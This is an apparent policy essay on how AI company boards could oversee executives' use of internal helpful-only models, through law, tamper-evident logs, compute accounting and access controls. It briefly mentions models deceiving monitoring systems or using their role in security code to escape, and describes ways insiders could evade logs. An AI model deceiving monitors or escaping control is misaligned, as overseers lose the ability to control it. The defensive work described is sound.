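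The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of what a dishonest executive might do with a model. It requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a chief executive personally directed a model through a cyberattack, the company could argue that the definition did not apply because the attack had human oversight. Spying on staff or outmanoeuvring the board would almost never qualify, and the laws do not count a fall in share value as damage.

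The bar for reporting incidents is also high. Transformer quoted Mackenzie Arnold as saying that OpenAI might not have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face under any of the three laws. Transformer also found that California had assigned one AI science adviser to review the quarterly summaries. The adviser cannot order a company to change anything. California's attorney general can sue a company for a misleading summary or for violating its own framework, but someone would first have to notice the problem. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the summaries public, but the legislature dropped that requirement after companies opposed it.

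New York's law may become the most demanding. The state's new office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask developers whether anyone has unlogged access to a helpful-only model. Cooley notes that California's agency has no comparable power.

### European law and the board

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that could be hundreds of times what an American state could demand for one violation.

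The Act does not clearly cover models that stay inside a company, because its rules for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that it might still cover them, because the Act also applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and an explanatory passage treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. An internal model with access to the company's code and tools would probably count. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover the use of AI to speed up commercial development.

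This interpretation is plausible but untested. It also depends on the company using the system in the EU, and a chief executive's use of it in San Francisco might not count.

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta declined. Signatories must assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release.

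The Code goes further than the American laws on board supervision. Its signatories agree to assign oversight of how the company handles these risks to the "management body in its supervisory function" (at an American company, the board) or to another suitable independent body. The overseers should also receive assurance, from inside the company and where appropriate from outside, that its safety measures are adequate. A committee can do this work, and the safety committees at OpenAI and Anthropic would probably qualify.

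This gives directors a good reason to ask about internal models. But the Code does not list facts that executives must volunteer, and it does not require them to report their own use. A board could receive every assurance the Code calls for and still not know the chief executive had a private helpful-only model.

### Three gaps in the AI laws

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared California's, New York's and the EU's rules with a federal bill. They found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and regulators' lack of information.

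The scope is unclear partly because neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word might refer to how many people use a model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on it. Judged by the number of users, one executive's use for three months would seem limited, even if the model were the company's most dangerous.

Scheduled assessments suit products that change only when a new version comes out. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company decides which changes are large enough to disclose. An executive could also have an engineer remove a model's refusals the day after its quarterly assessment.

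Regulators' lack of information is the hardest gap to close. They can often demand details of a system only if they already know it exists, and they may not know about an internal model. The quarterly summaries do not have to include test data, and the state laws that Kwon and Casper studied provide no independent way to check the summaries. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site with direct access to monitoring data.

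Since January, Illinois has passed its law and Congress has received a second bill, the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set heavier duties for larger developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The table updates Kwon and Casper's comparison.

| Law or bill | Unclear scope | Assessments fixed in time | Regulators' lack of information | Change since January 2026 |
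|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably covers internal systems, but no court has decided | Company judges when a change requires a new assessment | For internal models, mainly a general safety framework | Commission can now impose fines |
| California SB 53 | "Extensively" undefined | Quarterly summaries | No test data and no register of developers | None to its text |
| New York RAISE | "Extensively" undefined; only models developed or used in New York | Quarterly summaries | Register names developers but not their models | Amendments signed in March |
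| Illinois SB 315 | "Extensively" undefined | Quarterly summaries, with yearly audits from 2028 | Register names developers but not their models | New law |
| Federal bills | The older bill has no means of enforcement before release; FRONTIER would reach internal use | The older bill centres on checks before release | Officials must first learn which model is dangerous | FRONTIER introduced in July |

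The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the bill would also bar states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any rules stricter than the federal ones. By the end of that month, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

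Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without endorsing any. Legal duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether it runs with reduced safeguards, so that a company could not avoid them by calling the work research. Executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems or their uses could also be personally liable. This remedy seems best suited to undisclosed use by leadership, because a fine of $1 million on the company would hardly deter its chief executive. But it would punish only false statements, so it might not reach an executive who is never asked about such use.

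### Who would have to be told

If the chief executive's three months ran from September to November 2026, the work took place in California, and the model was large enough for SB 53 to cover it, the company would normally owe the Office of Emergency Services one summary of internal risk during that time. The summary would describe whatever assessments the company had made, but would not have to name the people who used the model.

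Staff who did not know about the chief executive's use could leave it out of the summary in good faith. The company would be in more trouble if staff wrote that the company logged all use of helpful-only models and the chief executive approved the summary knowing this was false. A court might then treat the chief executive's knowledge as the company's own, and the statement could count as materially misleading.

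In early 2027, the company would also have to send similar summaries to New York and Illinois if their laws covered the model, but neither state would require it to identify the executive. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have the company's general safety framework but no report of this particular use. If the work was personal and the company was listed, it might eventually disclose the computing time to investors as a perk.

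A chief executive would have to tell the directors about using a frontier AI model if that use affected a board decision in which the executive had a personal interest. Otherwise, the directors would probably have to learn about it from someone else. SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous warnings from safety staff with directors every quarter, but only warnings about catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

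The company would have to report serious misbehavior by the model itself to somebody outside the company. For example, if the model deceived the company's monitoring systems in a way that clearly increased the risk of a catastrophe, California would require a report within 15 days of the company discovering the incident, even if nobody had been hurt. With logging switched off, however, the chief executive might be the only person able to discover it.

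If the chief executive used the model for company work and nothing went wrong, the law would probably not require disclosure. The board could adopt a rule requiring executives to report any use of an unlogged or helpful-only model. A chief executive who knowingly broke the rule would find it much harder to claim good faith in a Delaware court. If the company also included the rule in its published safety framework, breaking it could violate SB 53.

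## What records would reveal

A board that requires executives to report their use of unlogged models needs a way to check that they do, and two kinds of record would help. An access log records who could or did reach a model, and when. A usage log records what people asked a model and what it answered or did. Several computer systems handle each request, and each can keep its own records, so an executive who wanted to leave no trace would have to prevent or delete records in more than one system.

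### One request, step by step

Suppose a chief executive asks an unreleased model at 9 p.m. to use files on the company's network to look for weaknesses in a rival's finances.

The executive first signs in through the company's identity system, which can record the account, the device and the time. The executive's request to use a model then goes to a gateway, a program that checks whether the account may use that model. The gateway can record the requested model and whether it allowed the request.

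Next, the request reaches a model server, a group of chips with the model's weights loaded. The server can record the exact version of the model, its settings (including the system prompt and any safety filters), how much text it processed and how long the chips worked. If the model opens files or runs programs, the systems that hold those files can keep records too. When the answer comes back, the company can store the whole conversation.

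| Record | What it can show about the executive | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The executive's account was in use on a particular device at 9 p.m. | Whether the executive or an assistant was typing |
| Gateway | The account asked for the unreleased model | Whether anyone used the model without going through the gateway |
| Version and settings | The model was helpful-only, or had an altered system prompt | Whether there was a good reason for that |
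| Content | The question and the answer | What the executive did with the answer |
| Tools used | Which files the model opened and which programs it ran | Whether the executive wanted this or the model chose to do it |
| Computing time | How much work the chips did | What the work was for |

An investigator would need to put these records together, which can be hard. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot has recommended an unsuitable mortgage. To find out what went wrong, the bank has to establish which version of the model was running, with what settings and on whose approval, but this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails.

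Under one proposal, every system would record events in the same format, with the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event and an identifier for the model. An investigator could then list in order everything that happened to one model. The proposal comes with a small open-source program meant to show that adopting the format takes few changes to existing software. A board's investigator looking into an internal model would need a similar list.

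Ojewale and colleagues point out that even a complete timeline establishes the order of events without showing that one caused another. If the executive asked the model about a company on Monday and bought its shares on Wednesday, the directors would have good reason to ask questions but no proof yet that the model's answer led to the purchase.

Delegation is a bigger problem, because if the executive tells an engineer to make the request, every record will name the engineer. Similarly, if an AI agent runs for a week under its own account, the records may name the agent instead of the executive. A company can require each agent's account to name the person who started the agent, but a spoken instruction to an engineer leaves no record in any of these systems, so the board would have to hear about it from the engineer.

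### Copies, permissions and changes to logging

The gateway can record only the requests that pass through it, so someone who copied the weights to other chips could run the model there without the company recording anything. A record of who copied the weights and where the copy went may be more useful than thousands of stored conversations. It would show that private use was possible, but not that it happened. A copy made for a safety test looks the same as one made for private use, so the company also needs to record what happens to each copy.

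Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies count separately the people who can send requests to an internal model, those who can retrain it and those who can access its weights. The last count includes access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company might otherwise forget to guard. They also recommend counting the people who can use versions with reduced safety filters. These figures are meant for regulators. Directors would also need to know which executives were among the people counted.

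Each change in permission should have its own entry. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, the entry for an approval or exception records who made the decision, why, what it covers and any limits. An entry might show that the head of security had given the chief executive access to a helpful-only model for one week to prepare a demonstration. If the access was still open two months later, a director could ask why. The entry would not show whether the executive had ever used the model.

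The most useful record for a board may be the list of changes to logging settings. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording what a company logs and how long it keeps those logs. If an administrator exempted the chief executive's account from logging, the list would show the exemption even though the later conversations weren't logged. The list should be short, and directors could read it without seeing anyone's conversations.

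Some gaps in the records will be accidental, because systems fail and software updates break things. A commenter on *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* remarked that AI systems asked to improve code sometimes remove essential features, and thought that security checks could disappear the same way. At companies where AI writes most of the code, logging could easily be removed too. A gap that affects everyone for an afternoon is probably a fault, but a three-month gap for a single executive needs a better explanation.

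### How a log can expose tampering

An administrator with enough authority can edit an ordinary log file. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the methods behind such logs to work by Merkle in 1988, Haber and Stornetta in 1991, and Schneier and Kelsey in 1999.

They rely on hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short string called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

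The simplest tamper-evident log is a chain. The computer calculates the hash of each entry together with the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

Suppose entry 2 records that the chief executive used a helpful-only model, and an administrator changes this to "standard model". The entry's contents no longer match its hash, and an auditor who recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the mismatch at entry 2.

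A careful administrator would recalculate the hash of entry 2 and of every entry after it, which would produce a new chain with no mismatches. Deleting the newest entries would leave a shorter chain that also passed the test. To catch either trick, somebody outside the administrator's control must have saved a copy of the latest hash before the change.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a logging service that can check whether its logs have changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also argues that this check depends on trusting AWS, so it is no use in a dispute with AWS. An AI company's internal log has a similar problem, because the people who run it ultimately work for the chief executive.

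A 32-byte hash is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so a board could include the latest one in the minutes of every meeting. If someone later rewrote the earlier entries, the chain would no longer match the minutes.

### Checking one entry among a million

Chains are slow to check because an auditor who wants to confirm that one old entry belongs to the log has to work through all the entries after it. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) proposed a faster design based on Merkle trees. Their prototype needed 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a log of 80 million events contained a randomly chosen event, and they estimated that a chain might need 800 megabytes.

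In a Merkle tree, the computer hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, there are four hashes after the first round of pairing, then two, then the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor that entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The two will not match if anyone has altered entry 3.

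Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total 640 bytes. The auditor would need about 17 megabytes to check an entry halfway along a chain of the same length. The tree also helps with confidentiality, because the auditor sees only the entry in question and hashes of the rest.

A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes both proofs for public logs of website certificates, the files browsers use to confirm a site's identity. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the second proof needs at most 21 hashes. A board's auditor could run this check every quarter, starting from the root recorded at the previous meeting.

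A dishonest company could still keep two logs, one complete and one without the executive's entries, and show the second to the board. Each would pass its own tests. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can show different versions of it to different people. Crosby and Wallach propose that the people who receive the roots compare them. If the board, an outside auditor and a regulator all held the same root for the same date, the company could not have shown them different logs.

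Tamper-evident logging takes too little computing power for cost to be a good reason to go without it. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day. But somebody has to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that if its operators know nobody will audit an entry, they can tamper with it undetected.

### Entries that nobody made

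All these methods protect an entry only after it has reached the log. If the executive's request was never logged, the chain will still be intact and the tree will still produce valid proofs for every other entry. Crosby and Wallach say that insiders with high-level access may want to act without leaving an entry, but their design assumes that whatever submits events to the log does so honestly.

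Website certificates suggest a partial solution. According to Laurie and colleagues, browsers are eventually meant to reject any certificate missing from the public logs, so that issuers have to log them all. An AI company could similarly have its model servers refuse any request that lacked a receipt from the log. This would work as long as nobody changed the servers' software, but it wouldn't cover a copy of the weights running elsewhere.

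Finding that copy requires evidence from outside the log, some of which can come from the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre adds up all the work it has declared and compares the total with what its chips could have done in the same period. If the two are close enough, the chips had too little spare capacity for a large secret project. The method is meant for governments checking each other's AI development, but a board could make the same comparison for its own company.

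A hypothetical company with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If training, experiments, customers, staff use, repairs and idle time account for all but 0.5% of this, 108,000 chip-hours are missing, equal to 50 chips running day and night for the whole period. That could be enough to keep a group of AI agents at work throughout, so the directors should want an explanation.

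*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests counting chip-hours with electricity meters attached to the servers, along with cameras and packaging that would reveal tampering. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. A board could probably start more simply, with the finance department's records. The paper notes that the industry already bills by the chip-hour, so those records may contain most of the figures.

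Counting the operations that chips perform, instead of the hours they run, can produce false alarms because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run declared as 10²⁵ operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Training speed can also vary without repeated work. Baker and colleagues report that Meta found a variation of 1–2% with the time of day. Differences this large would hide an unexplained 0.5%.

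The total can also add up when the descriptions are false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre to answer users' requests and 20% to train models, but uses all of it for one large training run. The accounts could likewise list an executive's project as safety testing, or its chips as idle. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a dedicated processor that could verify what chips had been doing, including whether they were idle or offline. A board without such equipment could have an auditor pick a few declared projects and ask to see their results.

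Comparing several kinds of record makes a false account harder to maintain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking logs of which chips were assigned to which customers against bills and, where available, power-use data. It notes that companies could falsify such documents, and describes an indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive. US prosecutors accused them of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included setting out fake servers with serial-number stickers for inspectors to find.

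Compute accounting would almost certainly miss one person's conversations. An executive who had eight of the 10,000 chips to themselves for an hour every day would use 720 chip-hours in 90 days, or about 0.003% of the total. The conversations could even add no chip-hours, because a server works on many requests at once and may not run any longer for one more. Comparing the amount of text each server processed with the amount in the usage log would be a more sensitive test, but it would rely on counters that the company's own engineers maintain.

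Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that some of the most worrying uses may need little computing power. The comparison also covers only the chips on the company's list, so it would miss an executive who took the weights and ran them on chips rented elsewhere. It is a good way to detect a secret training run or a large group of agents, but it is unlikely to reveal that someone used a model to spy on a director.

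### Leaving the recorded channel

Leaders can avoid a log without altering it by using channels it doesn't cover. US rules require securities firms to keep their business communications. In December 2021, the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because employees had for years discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email, and the firm had kept none of those messages. The practice was not hidden inside the firm, and managing directors and other senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce the rules did it themselves.

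In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties totaling more than $1.1 billion against 16 other firms with the same problem, and again the people involved included senior executives. The firms' official archives could have passed every test for tampering, because the missing conversations had never been in them.

The 16 firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their staff, and investigators could also look for copies that recipients might have kept. A private conversation with a model has no human recipient, so if the company stores nothing, the only copy may be whatever the executive chose to save.

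An AI company is better placed than a bank in another respect. WhatsApp served the bankers just as well as the official system, but an executive who switches to a rival's public model gives up the advantage of their own company's unreleased one. Keeping that advantage requires access to the company's servers or a copy of the weights, and both can leave records. But an executive who is content with a public model's advice needs neither.

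### How much to log

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that companies should log all internal use, analyse the logs and follow up on anything concerning. He thinks companies will probably also need systems that can step in while a model is working as models become more capable.

Adler worries mainly about the models themselves. They help write the security code that is supposed to contain them, and one might use that role to escape. He argues that a carmaker can test a prototype on its own grounds without endangering the public, but an AI company is more like a laboratory working with new pathogens. He therefore thinks companies should monitor internal use even if they completely trust their employees.

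With this reasoning, a board can justify logging the chief executive's AI use without accusing him or her of anything. A model that might misbehave is no safer when a senior person uses it, so exempting executives would leave a gap in the company's protection against its own AI. Directors can object to an exemption for that reason alone.

Companies have begun to do part of what Adler wants. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, frontier companies have separate AI models review transcripts of their internal agents' actions, and people then examine anything suspicious. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also told METR in early 2026 how they monitored internal use. Much of that information was not public, and the companies could have details removed from METR's report or leave the exercise without a public announcement.

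None of this shows that any company logs every conversation, or that executives' conversations are included. Adler advises assuming that a company cannot see all its internal use unless it specifically says it can. The monitors GovAI describes check for agents that misbehave. A monitor that checks only for disobedience might not flag an agent that compiles a file on a director at its user's request.

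Reviewers would therefore need a rule to compare the log with. Stix and colleagues recommend internal usage policies that set out who may use the most advanced systems and under what conditions, with technical monitoring and human review to enforce them. If the policy bans anyone from using an internal model to investigate a director, a reviewer who finds such a request will know that it broke the policy.

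Delaney and colleagues want companies to tell regulators whether they log all interactions with internal models and whether they search the logs for unusual patterns. They recommend confidential disclosure because a public description could help a malicious insider avoid detection. Confidentiality is a sensible protection against an engineer, but it does little against a chief executive, who can ask how the system works.

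Complete logs would also contain much that is none of the board's business. Staff may ask a model about an illness, a divorce or a difficult manager. A log meant to restrain executives could therefore give them another way to spy on staff. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording every export of evidence from a log. A company could also record every search of the log, including those by executives.

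They also suggest putting only hashes and edited summaries in the main log, with the full content in a separate store that fewer people can open. An investigator could later use the hash to check whether anyone has changed a conversation, and if somebody has deleted it, the hash will remain as evidence that it took place. The company should add random data before hashing, because otherwise a snooper could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

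Legal privilege is a harder problem. In the United States, it generally allows a client to keep confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice out of court, but the client can lose that protection by showing them to outsiders. A log might contain a lawyer's draft advice on a merger or the company's defence in a lawsuit. The company has good reason to keep such material from most reviewers, but an executive could abuse privilege by claiming it for everything.

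When lawyers withhold privileged documents in a lawsuit, they list each one's date, author and general subject. A company could treat privileged conversations with AI models similarly, always recording the account, time and model version and sealing only the content. An independent lawyer could then check a sample of the sealed conversations. Privilege over the company's legal advice normally belongs to the company, so an executive would usually have a weak case for using it to keep company records from the board. This reasoning doesn't extend to advice from the executive's personal lawyer, which the executive would be wise to keep off the company's models.

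The strongest argument against storing everything is security. The log of an AI company's internal models would contain unreleased research, descriptions of weaknesses in the company's systems and, from tests of helpful-only models, possibly instructions for serious crimes. A thief might find it more useful than any single document the company owns. Encryption and strict limits on access reduce this risk, but only deleting the content eliminates it.

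Logs that are deleted too early can't be audited. Some companies might keep logs for only 30 days, the minimum in the Future of Life Institute's list of possible safeguards. A board that meets every three months would then find that the logs of most conversations since its last meeting had been deleted. Crosby and Wallach's design lets a company remove old entries under rules agreed in advance and prove that it has removed nothing else.

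A sensible rule would be to keep the access log for years, since it is small and reveals little, and to delete the content of ordinary conversations after about six months. The company could keep the content longer when the user was an executive or the model was helpful-only. A thief would then have far less to steal, and the directors would still have time to find a reason to check the records.

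## Access controls that also bind executives

Access controls can block an executive's use of a model, whereas logs can show it only afterwards. But most controls bind staff more tightly than leaders, because leaders own the controls and can usually waive them. Auditors call this management override. For example, if every payment above $10,000 needs a second signature, a clerk can't avoid the rule, but a finance director can tell the clerk to exempt one supplier. Since 2002, American auditing standards have required auditors to treat override as a risk at every company, however honest its managers seem.

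A chief executive at an AI company could tell the head of security to open an account on an unreleased model. The head of security could refuse, but might then lose their job.

### How FTX exempted one customer

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, is a well-documented case of management override through software. A company could exempt its chief executive's account from its AI controls in much the same way, although the FTX case did not involve a frontier model.

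FTX let customers trade with borrowed money if they deposited other assets as security. FTX claimed that its software checked each customer's position every 30 seconds and, if the deposit was too small, sold the customer's assets until the deposit was large enough. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive, praised this system to investors and to Congress. He also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of FTX's largest customers.

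According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Bankman-Fried ordered code that let Alameda's account fall below zero. He also exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation and repeatedly raised its credit limit, eventually to tens of billions of dollars. No other customer had these privileges, though Bankman-Fried told the Wall Street Journal in July 2022, "There are no parties that have privileged access." Alameda used the privileges to take billions of dollars that other customers had deposited.

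An auditor who tested the software with an ordinary customer's account could have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have had to look for accounts exempt from the usual rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission alleged that the relevant code was labelled "allow negative flag", according to The Block's *FTX used 'weird Korean account' to mask Alameda liabilities, CFTC says*. A list of the accounts with that flag would have included Alameda's. Similarly, testing an AI company's controls from an engineer's account reveals little about the controls on the chief executive's account.

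FTX also lacked separation of duties, the rule that no one person can both carry out a sensitive act and approve or record it. The SEC alleged that Bankman-Fried borrowed more than $1.3 billion from Alameda, and that for two of the loans he was both the borrower and, as Alameda's chief executive, the lender. A separate SEC complaint alleged that Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, helped create the code that let Alameda take customers' money. Wang owned 10% of Alameda, so one of the engineers best placed to object to the code stood to gain from it.

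John Ray, who had worked on Enron's bankruptcy, replaced Bankman-Fried. His sworn *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022) confirms that FTX had secretly exempted Alameda from some of the automatic sales. It also describes how staff requested payments in an online chat, where supervisors approved them with emojis, and how the company used an unsecured group email account to access the private keys that controlled its cryptocurrency. Auditors had approved the 2021 accounts of FTX's main businesses, but Ray advised the court not to rely on them. In *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III* (2022), he told Congress that senior managers could access the systems holding customers' assets, and that no security controls prevented them from redirecting those assets.

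Bankman-Fried was FTX's only director until the summer of 2021, according to Antigua News Room's *Antigua on world stage as FTX meltdown reveals Antigua’s involvement*, so for the first two years the board knew about the exemption. FTX then told investors it would add two independent directors, an HSBC executive and an Antiguan lawyer. It is unclear whether either knew about Alameda's privileges. Ray understood that many companies in the group had never held a board meeting, but he did not say which.

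A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026 (Associated Press, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction*, 2026). By the time anyone stopped him, FTX owed customers, investors and lenders over $11 billion that it did not have.

### Six controls for a chief executive

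A chief executive may have a good reason to use a dangerous model. For example, they might want to show a visiting minister what an attacker could do with a helpful-only model. A company with good controls could approve this quickly and still keep the chief executive from using the model for anything else.

**Named accounts.** The chief executive and any assistant or engineer helping with the demonstration would each sign in with an account that nobody else uses. Shared accounts, like FTX's group email, would not give access to the model.

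**Access would be temporary.** The chief executive's access would begin on Thursday morning and end automatically that evening. Stix and colleagues suggest permissions that expire, which are common in computer security. Automatic expiry is especially useful with executives because few employees want to tell the chief executive that their access has ended.

**Approval by two people.** Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from the rules for nuclear weapons, which require two people to act together. This would add little protection if both people report to the chief executive. In most companies nearly every reporting line ends there, so at least one approver needs a different boss. That approver could be the head of internal audit, provided that only the board's audit committee can set that person's pay or dismiss them. The other approver should understand the model well enough to ask why,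 say, a demonstration needs access to the staff's messages.

**Emergency access that alerts the board.** Many hospitals let doctors open a patient's restricted records in an emergency, then review why they did it. Engineers call this "break-glass" access. A chief executive could likewise get a few hours' access to a model without approval, while the system automatically notified a designated director. The system should send the alert before it grants access, so that the chief executive can't use the model to block the alert.

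**Restrictions on helpful-only models.** Forethought suggests making helpful-only models, which lack guardrails, available only through systems that log and monitor their use, or only with several people's permission. A company could also avoid training such models, but its safety testers would lose a useful tool. Restricting access to the official helpful-only model isn't enough, because researchers often retrain models and could produce another one, even by accident. Stix and colleagues therefore want companies to prevent staff from running large retraining jobs without monitoring. Small jobs need monitoring too, since very little retraining can remove a model's refusals.

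Tamper-evident logs can reveal that someone has changed or deleted an entry, but they can't restore it. The board could therefore pay an outside firm to keep a second copy of the logs and forbid the firm to take instructions from executives. A company worried about leaks could encrypt the copy and give the key only to the board's lawyer.

Somebody could still waive each of these controls:

| Control | Who could still waive it | What could reveal the waiver |
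|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | An administrator who creates a second account for the executive | A comparison of accounts with the staff list |
| No permanent access | Whoever sets the expiry dates | A list of permissions that have stayed open unusually long |
| Two-person approval | The two approvers acting together, or engineers who can change the approval software | The software's change history |
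| Emergency access | The chief executive, by calling something an emergency | The alert to the director |
| Limits on helpful-only models | Researchers who can retrain a model, or managers who can exempt them | Records of retraining jobs and copied weights |
| Outside log custody | The board, or engineers who control what the outside firm receives | Gaps between the firm's copy and other records |

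Companies can't remove all these powers, because somebody has to be able to repair their systems. But they can realistically aim to stop a chief executive from waiving a control alone or in secret.

To make security hold against even the most senior insiders, Forethought would also divide the work of building a model between teams. Different people would control each stage, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review all the code. The company would also save a hash of the weights in several safe places right after training, so that anyone could later check them for tampering.

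Finally, Forethought proposes that testers try, under conditions as realistic as possible, to gain access to a model without guardrails and to plant a secret loyalty. A board could ask them to start with the simplest method, which is to phone an administrator late at night and say the chief executive needs access immediately.

Forethought acknowledges that many of these measures could slow research or create legal risk. It argues that controls with little effect on productivity are more likely to last, because a leader will find it harder to justify removing them. This is a good argument for named accounts and expiring permissions, which barely affect productivity, but a weaker one for having several people review all the code at a company where AI writes most of it.

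### Who would decide on access

Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies to run controls like these. An internal deployment team, drawn from the company's technical and governance staff, would test each new model before anyone else used it. It would also enforce access limits and report its test results to an independent oversight board, separate from the board of directors.

The oversight board would decide whether the company could use the model internally at all. If the board approved internal use, it would write the usage policy. It could then review people's daily use of the model, audit their permissions and ask for outside tests. Software could automatically lock out anyone who broke the policy.

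Access would come in tiers. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security researchers, would have full access, while product and sales teams might have limited access or none. The company would restrict access further as its models became more capable.

Stix and colleagues base access tiers on what people need for their work, but their examples don't specify which tier a chief executive would belong to. Under such a system, a chief executive might often have less access than a junior security researcher, because chief executives need to know what a model can do but rarely need to retrain it or run it without safeguards.

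The proposal's main weakness is that the company's leaders might be able to overrule both bodies. The chief executive could dismiss members of the internal deployment team, since they are employees. Stix and colleagues see advantages in filling the oversight board with outside experts, but the company would appoint those experts. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that such a board might fail if others could disband it or overrule its decisions, and cite what happened after OpenAI's board fired Altman. It would help if the directors appointed the outside experts for fixed terms and executives could not remove them.

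Stix and colleagues also suggest that government officials could serve as the oversight board once models become important to national security. The company's chief executive couldn't fire them, but a head of state perhaps could, and might also want to misuse the models. Officials from several independent agencies would be safer than officials who all answered to one person.

Companies have published little about how their controls apply to their own leaders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, compares the frameworks of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Eleven cover the security of model weights, which METR describes as preventing access by "unauthorized actors", but a chief executive may well be authorised. All 12 include some form of accountability, meaning oversight of whether the company follows its own policy.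 This could cover executives' use of models, but executives' own access is not among the nine elements METR compared.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* names the CEO in its recommendation on misuse by staff, though the recommendation is non-binding. A 2025 version, which Stix and colleagues quote, referred more generally to insider risk and safe use by employees.

### Emergencies and founder control

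An executive might object that a crisis leaves no time to find two approvers. FTX faced such a crisis on the day it filed for bankruptcy. According to Ray, someone made at least $372 million in unauthorised transfers while the new managers were moving the remaining cryptocurrency to safety. An AI company might have to act just as fast if a thief were copying its weights or its agents had escaped.

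In most emergencies, the company needs to shut something down. It can let any senior manager stop a model alone while still requiring two people to approve new access. If the chief executive needs a restricted model immediately, perhaps to investigate a cyberattack, they can use emergency access but must explain it to a director afterwards.

A greater danger is that emergency access becomes routine. If the chief executive declares an emergency every week, the director may stop reading the alerts. The board could limit how many times emergency access can be used each quarter and require ordinary approval once that limit is reached.

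Controls are harder to maintain when a founder controls the company, because a founder who can replace the directors can eventually remove any control they impose. Bankman-Fried indirectly owned about 75% of FTX's main company, and, as far as Ray knew, no outside investor owned more than 2%. The outside investors were therefore poorly placed to insist on better controls.

But replacing directors takes time, and other people may notice. Forethought also points out that some safeguards would be hard for one leader to remove, because removing them would hurt other powerful people. For example, if a government's contract with an AI company required two-person approval, the founder could not drop the rule without breaking the contract.

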